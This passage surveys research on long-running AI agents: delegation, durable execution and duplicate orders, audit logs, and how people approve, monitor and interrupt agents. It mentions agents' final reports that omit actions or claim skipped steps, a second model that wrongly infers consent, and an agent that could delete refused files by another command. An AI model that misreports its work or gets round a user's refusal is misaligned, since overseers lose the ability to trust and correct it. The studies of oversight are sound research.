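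Formal proof suits delegation well because a long proof can be divided into smaller statements, called lemmas. The statement of a lemma is both the subagent's goal and its acceptance test, and the checker decides whether the submitted proof meets it. Other agents can then use the lemma without reading its proof or trusting the agent that wrote it. The coordinator doesn't have to read every agent's report carefully, which would be impossible with 1,000 agents.

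Scaling the earlier gate calculation up to a project with 1,000 parts shows how much the checker matters. With the same 99% success rate and independent errors, the chance that every part is right without any checking is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

Now suppose a fallible verifier catches 80% of errors, never rejects correct work, and sends each rejected part back until it passes. The share of accepted parts that are wrong is

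(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.2) ≈ 0.002

The whole project then has about a 13% chance of being right. With a perfect verifier, the chance is 100%, and the agents need only about 1% more attempts. At this scale, the project still fails most of the time with a verifier that would be quite good for a short task.

The checker explains only part of the achievement, because it rejects bad proofs but the agents still had to find ones that passed. A proof of the theorem published in the 1990s also gave them a head start on the plan. People still need to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, which is fairly easy for a theorem that fits on one line.

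Most delegated work has no comparable check. Tomašev and colleagues put mathematical proofs and formally verified code at one end of a scale, where an agent can delegate without trust, and open-ended research at the other, where it needs trusted agents or expensive oversight. Ordinary software is in between, because tests catch many errors but not all. The success with Fermat's Last Theorem is therefore good evidence that large teams of agents work in formal mathematics, but much weaker evidence that a team of 1,000 agents would work for writing a market analysis.

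### Training a model to delegate

Instructions in a harness may not be enough to make a model delegate. Lan and colleagues ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, in their SearchSwarm harness, and it never called a subagent. They then recorded research sessions using other models in the same harness and kept the main-agent sessions that ended in a correct answer. They trained Tongyi on these and the matching subagent sessions. In some of the recordings, a strong main agent worked with weaker subagents, so it had to divide the work more carefully and check their reports.

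After training, the model's score on BrowseComp rose from 43.4% to 68.1%. More than 70% of the main agent's tool calls on this test were to subagents. When it acted directly, it often opened pages that subagents had cited, which suggests that it had also learned to verify their reports.

The training helped even without subagents. With the delegation tool switched off, the trained model scored 52.0% on 200 BrowseComp questions, compared with 43.5% for the original. Lan and colleagues suggest that it had learned to break problems down and track progress, which also helps an agent working alone. But a model also learns to search well from successful sessions. A comparison model trained on the same questions without delegation would show how much of the gain came from learning to delegate.

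These results suggest that models can learn skills that the harness first had to prompt. *MS-Eval* also suggests that delegation skill depends on the model, since different models missed between 8% and 80% of useful delegations under the same rules and examples. SearchSwarm's harness still enforces the limit on further delegation by giving subagents no tool for calling other agents.

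## A purchasing agent that runs for weeks and the record it leaves

Delegated research and coding usually finish within hours or days, but some business tasks take weeks, and the agent spends most of that time waiting for people. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent called Stock Replenisher that keeps a manufacturer supplied with parts. When a part runs low, the agent compares suppliers' offers, gets the procurement manager to approve the price, sends the order and tracks it until delivery. Approval may take two days and delivery three weeks. Meanwhile, the agent's process may restart, and messages may arrive late, twice or not at all.

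### How replay restores a task

*Durable execution* is a way of running programs so that they survive such interruptions. The runtime, which is the software that runs the agent's program, stores the result of every step that involves the outside world. Suppose the agent is buying 500 bearings and the log contains four results:

1. **Quotes:** Supplier A asks $4.00 per bearing and supplier B asks $4.20.
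2. **Model's choice:** Supplier A.
3. **Manager's decision:** Approved, up to $2,000.
4. **Purchase order:** Placed, order number 8812.

On day ten, while the agent is waiting for the delivery, the server crashes. A new process loads the log and reruns the program from the beginning. When the program requests quotes, the runtime returns the stored ones without contacting the suppliers. It does the same for the model's choice, the approval and the order. The program is soon waiting for the delivery again, without having sent anyone a second request.

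This works only if the program takes the same path every time. A language model might choose supplier B if the program called it again, so the runtime has to store the model's reply and reuse it. According to MetaCTO's *Durable Execution for AI Agents*, the current time, random identifiers and web requests need the same treatment.

Replay also makes recovery depend on a history that grows with every tool call. *Durable execution without history replay* (Abdelrahman, 2026) proposes saving the program's current position at set points and resuming from there.

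### One purchase order sent twice

Replay keeps a step from running twice only once its result is in the log. Suppose the supplier's system creates order 8812, but the connection drops before the reply reaches the agent. The log has no result for the purchase order, so the runtime sends it again and the supplier creates order 8813. The factory will receive 1,000 bearings, although the log contains only one successful order.

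A unique request key, called an *idempotency key*, prevents this. The harness creates the key before the first attempt, for example from the task ID and step number, and sends the same key with every retry.

| Event | Without a key | With a key |
|---|---|---|
| First request arrives | Supplier creates order 8812 | Supplier creates order 8812 and stores the key |
| Reply disappears | Log has no result | Log has no result |
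| Runtime sends the request again | Supplier creates order 8813 | Supplier finds the key and returns order 8812 |
| Bearings on order | 1,000 | 500 |

The supplier's system has to support idempotency keys, and every retry has to use the original key. A key based on the step number stays the same when the runtime retries a step. If the model issues the order again, the program treats this as a new step and creates a new key, so the supplier accepts a second order.

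*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* tested idempotency keys in simulated services. When every service accepted them, agents used them in 98% of episodes, and the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In the tests with delayed requests, agents retried 432 times with the original key and never created a duplicate. When the first attempt had no key, 68% of the 56 retries created a duplicate. Two agents made up a new key for the retry, and both duplicated the action. A harness could prevent this by assigning one key to each intended action and keeping it for retries.

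A database rule against repeated entries can also prevent duplicate actions. *UndoBench* (2026) simulated lost confirmations and had the agent's software simply retry the action. All 400 runs across five workflows with neither keys nor such a rule duplicated the action, while no runs did in a database task with the rule.

The agent could instead look for the first order before sending another. This fails if the first request is still in transit, because the agent finds no order and sends a second one before the first arrives. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* found that frontier models created duplicates in 56% of such episodes.

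The study also proves that checking can't solve this problem unless the delay has a known limit. Until a late request takes effect, the agent sees exactly what it would see if the request had vanished. An agent that always resends a vanished request will therefore also resend some late ones.

Waiting before checking works if the maximum delay is short and known. With delays of up to two hours, a harness that waited an hour before checking produced exactly one action in 84% of episodes, and the average episode took 50 minutes. When the harness attached keys automatically, 94% of episodes had exactly one action, and the average episode took a minute and a half.

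For late and repeated deliveries, features of the service, such as support for keys, accounted for 81% of the explained variation in duplicates, and the model accounted for 8%. In a separate comparison of four harnesses, the choice of harness accounted for none. This part of reliability therefore depends mostly on the supplier's system rather than the model or the harness. A harness can still reduce reliability. Automatic retries, a common default in software that calls other services, lowered the share of episodes with exactly one action from 72% to 50%.

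The problem persists in stronger models. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 mishandled a failed write in 11.8% of runs with deliberate faults, and Claude Opus 5 in 27.3%. In most of these cases the repeated write had no effect, but about a third produced a real duplicate, or roughly 4% of all runs with deliberate faults for Fable and 10% for Opus.

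### What a durable log doesn't fix

Prakash warns that "durable is not the same as correct". A key can prevent a purchasing agent from ordering the same bearings twice without establishing whether the first order exists. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested this problem by crashing an agent's software around the moment of an action. In 200 tests, the full system never repeated an action, while simpler versions did so 117 times. Xu then switched off *reconciliation*, the step in which the software checks the outside system for the action's outcome. The agent still created no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that followed a completed action, the software could not establish the outcome.

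A normal reply can mislead the agent too. In *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026), a test page saved its data five seconds after a click, and in all three trials the browser tool reported a successful click before the save. If the page had failed during those five seconds, a durable log would have marked the order step as completed although nobody had received the order, and replay would have skipped that step.

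Supplier A might raise its price from $4.00 to $4.60 while the manager is deciding, which would bring the total to $2,300. Replay would still return the stored quote of $4.00, because its purpose is to reproduce what the agent saw earlier. The harness therefore needs another step, just before the order, that fetches the current price, compares it with the approved limit and asks for a new decision if necessary. Luo and colleagues distinguish a memory of the past from a belief about the present. By that distinction, the old quote belongs in the log, but the agent shouldn't use it as today's price.

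The program may also change while a task is running. Suppose the company adds a credit check before the approval on day eight. After a crash, the new program tries to read a credit check result where the log contains the manager's decision. Temporal, a widely used system for durable execution, requires predictable code for this reason and lets developers keep several versions, according to *Durable Agents with Temporal* (2025). An order that started under the old version can then finish under it. But it will skip the credit check, so someone has to decide whether the new rule is important enough to apply to orders already under way.

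### A project memory that ran for eight months

Replay restores one task, but a software project also has to preserve decisions across hundreds of sessions, long after they have dropped out of the model's context. *Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) describes a research project of 633,000 lines of code, developed almost entirely through Claude Code since January 2026.

The agent's memory is a searchable database of documents, past conversations and code changes, with a separate list of decisions and failed approaches. After each session, a program proposes new entries for this list. The agent usually reviews them first, and Helwig checks the results in batches. Of 340 proposed entries, 106 were kept.

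The database came into use in May, and Helwig began recording its failures on 2 July, so the record covers two of the eight months. It counts runs of *hooks*, small programs that the harness starts at fixed moments, such as when a session begins or a prompt arrives. By 30 August the hooks had run 78,933 times and failed 85 times, or about once in 930 runs.

| Cause | Failures | What ended them |
|---|---|---|
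| Search faults and competition for access to the database | 34 | Helwig limited the search query |
| Text that the default Windows encoding rejected | 20 | All hooks switched to one standard encoding |
| Control characters in stored text | 14 | The system now cleans text before storing it |
| Output sent to a program that had already closed | 13 | The hook now ignores the error and continues |
| Duplicate entries from simultaneous hooks | 4 | Unknown |

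All but one of these failures occurred in the first three weeks, so the software became more reliable. But a failure was counted only when a hook reported an error, so a hook that ran normally but supplied an outdated or useless memory counted as a success. Helwig's statement that no failure was silent likewise covers only the types of failure the system was designed to detect.

Three incidents from August show what the count leaves out. All of them came to light during a ten-day period in which no hook failed:

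- **Slow searches:** The hook that runs on each prompt took 11.3 seconds instead of the permitted three. It was trying the wrong kind of network address first, and mismatched settings made the server reload a model twice. Fixing both faults cut the time to 1.6 seconds. The 580 offline tests had found neither.
- **A useless backup:** The backup search model represented text as lists of 768 numbers, but the database needed 1,024. The backup could never work and added about 18 seconds whenever the main model failed. The system now checks the size when someone configures the backup.
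- **Notes without a reader:** Two of the three notes that the memory added to real prompts went to automatic messages, where nobody had a decision to make. The system now skips such messages.

None of this shows that the memory improved the project. The best evidence for an improvement comes from the early months, when the agent proposed building a subsystem that already existed in three sessions in a row, even though the relevant documents were in its context each time. These proposals stopped after Helwig added an inventory that the agent must consult and a warning against rebuilding existing parts. But Helwig made both changes at once, while the models, the tools and Helwig's own skill were also improving, so it is unclear what stopped the proposals.

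The project never ran without the memory for a comparable period, so nobody knows how often the agent would have repeated work without it. Helwig didn't measure the time spent maintaining the memory, so even a real benefit might not have been worth the effort. The same people and agent that built the system also judged whether its notes were relevant.

Helwig has published a plan for an experiment that would turn the notes off for 14 days and compare that period with the previous 14 days. The result would count as evidence that the notes help if the agent proposed rebuilding existing parts at least twice without them and less often with them. The test is weak because, even if the notes made no difference and such proposals occurred independently, twice per period on average, the result would still favour the notes about 36% of the time. Several alternating periods across different projects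 would give a much clearer answer.

### Five questions for an auditor

Suppose an auditor examines the bearings order six months later. The table compares what the auditor could learn from the messages between the operator and the agent, from a plan file, and from an event log that the harness writes.

| Question | Chat transcript | Plan file | Event log |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent plan? | Partly, scattered across messages | Yes, but earlier versions may be missing | Only if the harness logs each plan |
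| What did someone authorise? | Only approvals given in the chat | Usually not | Yes, if it links each approval to an action |
| What ran? | The agent's account | Steps marked as done | Every call that went through the harness |
| What evidence supported acceptance? | Often only the agent's statement | Often only a "done" mark | Results, receipts and checks, if logged |
| Who made changes? | Only changes mentioned in the chat | Yes, with a version history | Yes, if each entry names a person or component |

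The agent's closing message is a poor substitute for a log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls and found that the final reports mentioned about one action in eleven. An auditor can't reconstruct the work from such a report, though the omissions aren't necessarily a fault, since a good summary leaves out routine steps.

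They also tested whether a report resembled the plan more than the actions:

Rep = C(R, P) − C(R, L)

C(R, P) is the share of the report's steps that appear in the plan in the same order, and C(R, L) is the same share for the log. Suppose an agent plans to read, edit and test a file, then skips the test but reports all three steps. C(R, P) is 1 and C(R, L) is 2/3, so Rep is +1/3.

Overall, reports didn't resemble the plan more than the log, but they leaned more towards the plan when the agent's actions had departed further from it. The measure is coarse because it sorts all actions into six types. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich couldn't establish how often reports were false, because the model that checked the claims accepted too many of them. It accepted 66 of 99, while a human reader accepted 36.

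Even the plan can be hard to identify. In 535 sessions, the agent had both a task list and plans in ordinary text, and the two agreed poorly (an F1 of 0.275). The task list usually followed the user's request, while the text described the next few changes to the code. An auditor who checks the agent's actions against only one of them may mistake actions that follow the other for departures from the plan.

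Long tasks are also harder to document because the harness replaces old messages with summaries. Liu's report for the United Nations University recommends keeping these summaries as official records. Some providers return summaries that people can't read, in which case the harness should at least record which model and settings produced them. Liu also recommends documenting the harness itself, including its tools, permissions and rules for keeping records. Otherwise an institution may know which model it used but not the conditions under which the model could act.

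Recording the plan separately from its execution makes some errors much easier to find. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes separate fields for the model's proposed action, the human approval and the command that actually ran. Suppose the model proposes 500 bearings and the manager approves them, but a fault in the ordering software changes the order to 5,000. The chat and the plan both contain 500, so the error appears only in the execution field. The design also records the version of the code, which would show whether an order went through before or after the company added its credit check.

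*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* takes the same separation further by keeping intent, authority and audit requirements apart from the software that does the work. It passes an identifier for each delegation with the task, because an ordinary log may record every call without showing who authorised it. The architecture is a proposal without test results.

The format in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) records how many times the agent has used each approval. In the duplicated bearings order, the count would show two attempts under one approval, even though the agent received only one reply. Each entry also contains a *hash*, a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone later alters an entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. The hash can't show whether the entry was true when the harness wrote it.

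Such records take little storage and add little delay. At 512 bytes per entry, a thousand entries take up about half a megabyte, not counting stored transcripts. *Auditable Agents* (2026) measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action before it runs and writing a tamper-evident record.

Designers disagree about whether to log the model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends recording it, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. *Agent Flight Recorder* deliberately omits it and stores only the proposed action. A sensible compromise is to store the rejected quotes as data, which an auditor can check, and to treat the model's explanation of its choice as an unverified claim.

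Even a complete log doesn't show which of several quotes led to the purchase if it only lists events in order of time. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) converts logs into diagrams that connect each result to the actions and data behind it. But no internal log would contain order 8812 if its confirmation never arrived, so the auditor has to compare the log with the supplier's records to find it.

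### Whether records help people find errors

Few studies have measured this, and the available ones are small. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. In the first study, participants had the agent's usual step-by-step record. One participant, ordering a pizza with two side dishes, read in the record that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. On another task, comparing the price of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

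The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A record of what the agent did can therefore make a wrong result more convincing.

For the final study, the researchers built a display that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it. Their accuracy rose by 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers don't consider meaningful. However, a study with 12 people could easily miss a moderate improvement. When participants overlooked an error, they were more confident in the agent with the new display than with the old one.

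*From Watching to Steering* (2026) gives more encouraging examples. One user opened a visual record of a long run, found three errors marked in red, and worked out that the agent had finished its research but failed to turn it into a web page. The user also worked out that letting the agent save its files directly would fix the problem. These are selected cases from the users' own projects, so they don't show how many errors people would have found with an ordinary log.

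None of these studies tests all five of the auditor's questions. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' work, found no benchmark that covers the whole chain of evidence. Researchers could test all five questions directly by planting known faults in finished runs, such as a duplicate order, an expired price or a quantity above the approved limit. They would give each reviewer a transcript, a plan file or an event log, then measure how many questions the reviewer answered correctly and how long it took.

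## Operators who approve, correct and interrupt

Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies judged an agent's work after the agent had finished. An operator can also change the plan before the agent acts on it, or stop the agent partway through. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

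These figures come from a model that read the transcripts and attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. The planning category includes choosing the goal and deciding what counts as done, so people didn't necessarily write 70% of the steps.

### Where an operator can act

A developer who asks an agent to repair a function that reads dates can influence the work at five points:

- **Plan review:** The developer reads the proposed steps before the agent edits anything, and accepts, rejects or changes them.
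- **Permission:** The harness pauses before a single action, such as deleting a file, until the developer approves it.
- **Questions:** The agent stops to ask for something it needs, such as whether the year "03" means 1903 or 2003.
- **Interruption:** The developer stops the agent while it is working and redirects it.
- **Acceptance:** The developer inspects the finished change and decides whether to keep it, even if it has passed an automated check.

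Unlike interruption, plan review and permission are validation gates, because the agent can't continue without an answer. With interruption, the agent carries on unless the developer notices a problem in time.

### How people use these controls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how Claude Code users behaved in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users had to approve each action, but they could switch to automatic approval. A *turn* is the work Claude does after a user's message until it next stops.

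| Behaviour | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (about 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. They still don't interrupt about 91% of turns, though half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to intervene.

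As tasks become more complex, Claude stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), while requests for approval account for 11%. People most often interrupt to provide missing technical context or a correction (32%).

When Claude Code asks permission for an action, users nearly always give it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the approval rate at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval.

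### What an approval rate can't show

A usage log records that someone approved a command, but not whether they read or understood it. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 97% of them. Rejected plans are ambiguous too, because a user may reject a sound plan after thinking of a better idea. Logs from one product also can't show whether someone later reviewed the code in another program.

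Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers to find out whether people notice dangerous requests. Partway through each coding session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This decline is consistent with people approving by habit, though testers who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer would. Anthropic published the result to support *auto mode*, its option to let a second model judge actions.

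Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so their approval would have added almost nothing as a second check.

Auto mode does worse on actions that arise in real work. It missed 17% of the 52 such actions in an earlier test by Anthropic. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the second model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The second model has to infer what the user meant to authorise, which a user reading the prompt would already know.

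*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for an informed decision. A request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

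### Whether reviewing a plan improves it

Users are more willing to reject plans, which suggests that reviewing plans may be a better use of their attention. The largest controlled study here only weakly supports the idea that reviewing plans makes results more reliable. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) assigned 248 people to four groups, which differed in whether participants could edit the agent's plan and whether they could correct its actions during execution. Each person worked on six simulated everyday tasks with an agent based on GPT-3.5. The table gives the share of correct results.

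| Task | Initial plan | No involvement | Edit plan | Correct actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay credit card | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
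| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Plan editing clearly helped only on the currency task. The plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it skipped a transaction. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, although few succeeded. On the alarm task, editing made a correct plan worse and lowered the success rate.

The trip task had a correct plan, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Reviewing the plan couldn't catch this error because it came later. Participants who could correct the agent's actions did better, but most still ended with a wrong result.

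People also had trouble recognising bad plans. In the groups that couldn't edit, between 79% and 97% of participants said they trusted each of the three flawed plans. These participants came from a crowdsourcing site and may have had less reason to care about the results than someone booking a real flight. The agent's model is very old, so the success rates don't apply to current agents. With a stronger model, reviewers would probably have fewer flawed plans to fix and more chances to damage a correct one.

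More elaborate editing tools don't seem to solve the problem. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 13 people at a research laboratory repaired plans that could contain errors. Ten preferred to inspect the plan before running it. Participants produced slightly better plans with basic editing tools than with a version that also let them merge steps or request changes to one part. Later in their sessions, they tired and began to accept plausible results without checking them. The study had no group without human review, so it can't show how much the review helped.

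A model can revise a plan badly even when the feedback is good. In a separate test on arithmetic problems, He and colleagues gave a model correct instructions for repairing a broken plan. 84% of the revised plans led to the right answer when the model rewrote the whole plan, compared with about 55% when it saw and rewrote only the selected part. A plan therefore needs another check after a small correction, because the new part may not fit the rest.

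The reviewer's knowledge probably also matters. In Anthropic's session data, users whom a model rated as novices at the task reached a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. A verified success required evidence such as a passing test or the user's confirmation. The comparison accounts for the type and estimated value of the task, but the ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may make the user look more expert.

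### Repairing the model behind a formal plan

Reviewers in these studies had to find the faults themselves. In *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning*, a formal solver finds conflicts between a request and what the machines on a modular production line can do. A database describes each machine's functions and limits, and the solver looks for a sequence of steps and settings that satisfies every constraint. If none exists, it returns a minimal set of conflicting constraints.

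Suppose a user requests a part with a drilled depth of 2 mm and wants it moved to station 15. The request goes through the following loop:

1. A language model matches the request to a formal description of the goal, and the user confirms it.
2. The solver finds that no plan exists and returns the conflicting constraints.
3. A language model explains that the drill works only at depths of 5 to 10 mm, and that the available transport doesn't reach station 15.
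4. The model proposes a depth of 5 mm and a different station.
5. If the user approves, another agent changes the database and the solver tries again.

When the researchers tested repairs on this case, the system needed two rounds because the second conflict appeared only after the first repair.

The user's approval matters because the repair changes the product. The solver can prove that a 5 mm hole is possible, but it can't determine whether the customer would accept one. The choice of station shows the need for approval even more clearly. In two of five runs, the language model proposed station 3, where the part started, instead of station 7, which the conveyor could reach. The solver could then produce a valid plan that left out the transport.

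The researchers evaluated 23 cases, using GPT-4o to analyse conflicts and GPT-4o mini for everything else. The system fully answered 9 of 10 questions about the machines and correctly handled all four feasible requests. It gave satisfactory explanations and repair proposals for three of four impossible requests. All five cases that tested the complete repair loop ended with a feasible plan. In one, a user reported a broken conveyor, and the system removed the conveyor from the database and found a plan that used other equipment.

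A repair counted as successful if the system applied the change and the solver then found a plan. A plan that left out the transport would meet this standard. The researchers confirmed that the system made no change without approval, but they did not test whether ordinary users would notice a bad proposal. If people approve repairs as readily as Claude Code users approve commands, they may accept a bad one, and the solver's guarantee would then apply to a problem they did not intend.

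### Fewer and better-placed approvals

One response to habitual approval is to ask less often and at more useful moments. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested this with 48 people who supervised simulated agents. An algorithm placed the checkpoints to minimise the expected time for checking, finding errors and redoing work. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance that the first error occurs at step m after the last check is

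P(m) = p^(m−1) × (1 − p)

In the shopping task, the agent had a 0.875 probability of getting each of the eight steps right, so it would complete all eight correctly only about 34% of the time. Each step took 20 seconds to redo. If the first step is wrong and the user checks only at the end, repeating all eight steps takes 160 seconds. A check after step four halves that time. If the error is in step eight, the earlier check saves no time.

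Intermediate checks reduced the average completion time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. The time fell by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5% when the error came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred intermediate checks to a single check at the end.

The comparison supports well-placed checks over a single late one, but it doesn't show that fewer approvals are safer. Zhou and colleagues used only simulations to compare their method with checking after every step. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so people had good reason to stay alert. The algorithm counts only time, so it would treat an email to the wrong person like any other step the agent could redo.

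In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that reducing the number of prompts can weaken protection. 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided whether to approve each action, and another relied on a model to review them. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

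The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But the group using them blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, roughly 20 percentage points less than the group that approved every action and 14.5 points less than the group with model review. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the task. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had explicitly approved 133.

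The individual-approval group blocked about 60% of unrequested actions, far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. The studies used different people and tasks, but the frequency of bad requests may explain part of the difference. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were unrequested, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to real work.

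A harness could instead require approval only for irreversible actions. In Anthropic's data from other developers' agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. If the same share applied to Claude Code, which takes about ten actions per user message, a user would see an approval request about once every 12 messages. People might read such rare requests carefully, but none of these studies tested that. Auto mode comes fairly close to this design, since it returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Even so, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

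Better prompts would also need to convey what a refusal means. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They recommend distinguishing the rejection of one action from the rejection of a whole approach. Otherwise, if a developer refuses a command that deletes a folder, the agent could try to delete the same files with a different command. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may have been tired of answering.
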